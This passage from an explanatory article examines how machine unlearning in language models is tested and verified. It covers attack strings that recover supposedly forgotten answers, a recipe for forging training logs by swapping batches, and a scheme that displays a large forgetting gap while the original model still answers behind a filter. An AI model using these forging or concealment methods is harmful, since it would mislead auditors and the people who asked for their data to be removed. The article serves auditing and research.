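In principle, then, the string could have held all the answers, but that doesn't mean it did. The attackers used fewer than ten questions to find it, although their search also drew on the original model, which knew many of the answers.

Feng and colleagues therefore deliberately tried to give a model answers through a string added to the prompt. They trained a small model on the biology test until it had memorised the questions, then used that model to search for the string. Putting the string before the questions raised the accuracy of an ordinary copy of the model from 39.9% to 53.8%. This copy had not undergone unlearning, so the string can't have reversed any. The string may have carried information about the answers, or just helped the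 model use knowledge it already had.

Retraining can mislead in a similar way. Microsoft's Phi-1.5 came out before the 200 fictional authors were invented. Yet after Feng and colleagues trained it on multiple-choice questions about some of the authors, it also did better on held-out questions about them. The questions must share patterns that help a model pick the right option, which is why the relearning test uses facts that don't imply one another.

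The answer format also affects how much a model appears to know. With the attack string, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when it chose a letter but only 26.3% when it wrote the answer out. In the Anthropic research, by contrast, the lettered questions made models look ignorant. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Pal, 2025) reviewed twelve methods and also concluded that multiple-choice scores often overstate how well unlearning has worked.

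Feng and colleagues' criticism is strongest against attacks that optimise a long string or retrain the model. It hardly applies to short English prompts that contain nothing about the answer, such as those Gupta and colleagues used, because a model that names the Prix Goncourt in reply didn't get the name from the tester.

### What a fair test needs

Feng and colleagues recommend limiting how much information an attack may add, reporting results in several formats, and treating any text the model still has memorised as a failure. The other studies suggest further requirements. Put together, a fair test would go roughly like this:

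1. Test the version that people will use, including any compression, since rounding the weights can bring knowledge back.
2. Write new questions and keep them from the developer, who could otherwise train the model or set a filter to handle them.
3. Ask each question directly, indirectly, under an alias and in other languages, and require written answers as well as choices.
4. Fix in advance how many attempts each attack gets and how much information it may put into the prompt.
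5. Run the same test on a model that never trained on the material, and count only the difference as remembered knowledge.
6. Have people check a random sample of the judge's decisions.
7. Report the number of independent questions, and the leak rate they can rule out.

The fifth step is the hardest because, as Shankar and colleagues note, retraining a large model for comparison isn't feasible. For a phone number, an easy substitute is to ask the model for the numbers of people who don't exist and see how often its guesses match numbers chosen at random. No substitute works as well for hazardous biology, where a model can work out some answers from general knowledge.

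### Why the weights can't prove it

A developer could also offer a log as evidence that the model never trained on Nora's page. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) explain in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* why this may prove nothing. They compare a model to a Lego castle made of bricks borrowed from friends. If one friend wants her brick back and the builder has an identical spare from someone else, the builder can give her the spare and leave the castle as it is, since it looks just like one built without her brick.

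The log they consider contains copies of the weights saved during training and the data used at each step. A verifier repeats the steps and checks that the results match, with a small tolerance because different computers round numbers differently. A dishonest developer could forge the log like this:

1. Find every step that used Nora's page. Each step trains on a batch of examples and averages their effects on the weights.
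2. Draw many other batches at random from the rest of the data.
3. Calculate where each of these batches would have moved the weights, and choose the one that comes closest to the real result.
4. Put that batch into the log in place of the original.

The weights haven't changed, but the log now describes a training run that never used Nora's page. Averaging makes this possible. If single examples shift the weights with variance $\sigma^2$, the chance that a batch of $b$ examples lands more than $\varepsilon$ away from the typical shift is at most

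$$\frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\varepsilon^2}$$

Larger batches have more similar effects, which makes it easier to find a substitute for one. Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000, the forged steps were within about a millionth of the real ones.

They conclude that "unlearned" can't be a property of the weights, because the same weights can come from training with or without a given page. An auditor can instead check whether the developer followed a particular procedure. This argument is about how to prove unlearning, and tests of the model are still useful. If the model recites Nora's number, the developer has failed to remove it, even if the log shows that every step was followed.

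Forging may also be harder than the experiment suggests. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) argues that suitable substitute data is extremely rare unless someone constructs it, and that a forged step usually leaves a larger error than ordinary rounding. Thudi and colleagues expect an arms race between forgers and verifiers.

Some researchers are designing unlearning procedures that outsiders can check. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses cryptography to prove that a developer carried out the stated unlearning steps, and includes defences against known ways of forging them. *TrustErase* (2026) relies on an independent authority to do the initial training, give the developer secret keys and certify to each user that the unlearning they requested was done, but a regulator is unlikely to train a leading commercial model itself. Even a flawless proof covers only the pages on the developer's list. If the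 list omits the directory site's copy, the developer can prove that it followed the procedure while the model still retains Nora's number.

### Who could check a closed model?

Outsiders could check delistings because Google let them see its results both with and without the hidden links. Xue and colleagues needed only a search page to do this. But a developer that alters a closed model normally replaces the old version, so the public can't compare the two.

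The developer still has both, and could publish a comparison. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose measuring how much less probable a text has become. For an answer of $n$ tokens, with $p_0$ as the old model's probability for a token and $p_u$ as the new model's, the gap is

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(\log p_0(y_t) - \log p_u(y_t)\right)$$

If $G$ is large for the forgotten texts and close to zero for the others, the developer has some evidence that it did what the user asked. But outsiders may also notice a large change and work out that somebody requested a deletion, as they did from missing search results. Tiwary and colleagues tested how well eleven unlearning methods provided this kind of evidence, kept the request secret, made the model forget the texts and preserved its other knowledge. None did well on all four.

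Their own solution shows why such evidence isn't enough. Where the gap is too small, they train the new model directly to widen it, until each token of a forgotten answer is on average about 400 times less probable. Then, to hide the gap from users, they have the original model draft every reply and use the new model, in effect, as an output filter that rejects drafts containing forgotten material. The developer can therefore show an impressive gap while still answering questions with the original model, whose weights still contain everything.

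Nora can check a closed chatbot only by asking it questions. The CNIL suggests that people who want their data removed send the developer any prompts that reveal it. If the chatbot gives Nora's number, she has proof that the model still knows it. If it doesn't, she can't tell whether the model no longer has the number or a filter is hiding it. Academic researchers can ask many more questions, but they can't switch the filter off either.

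A thorough check would need someone with inside access to the company, such as a regulator or an evaluator the developer has agreed to admit. That person could run the old and new models side by side without filters, ask questions the developer hasn't seen, and search the training records for copies. Thudi and colleagues also suggest that a regulator could take on verification for users, who would never have the resources to do it themselves.

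But this kind of audit requires the developer to keep the old model, which still contains Nora's number, and the auditor to have a copy of the number to search for.
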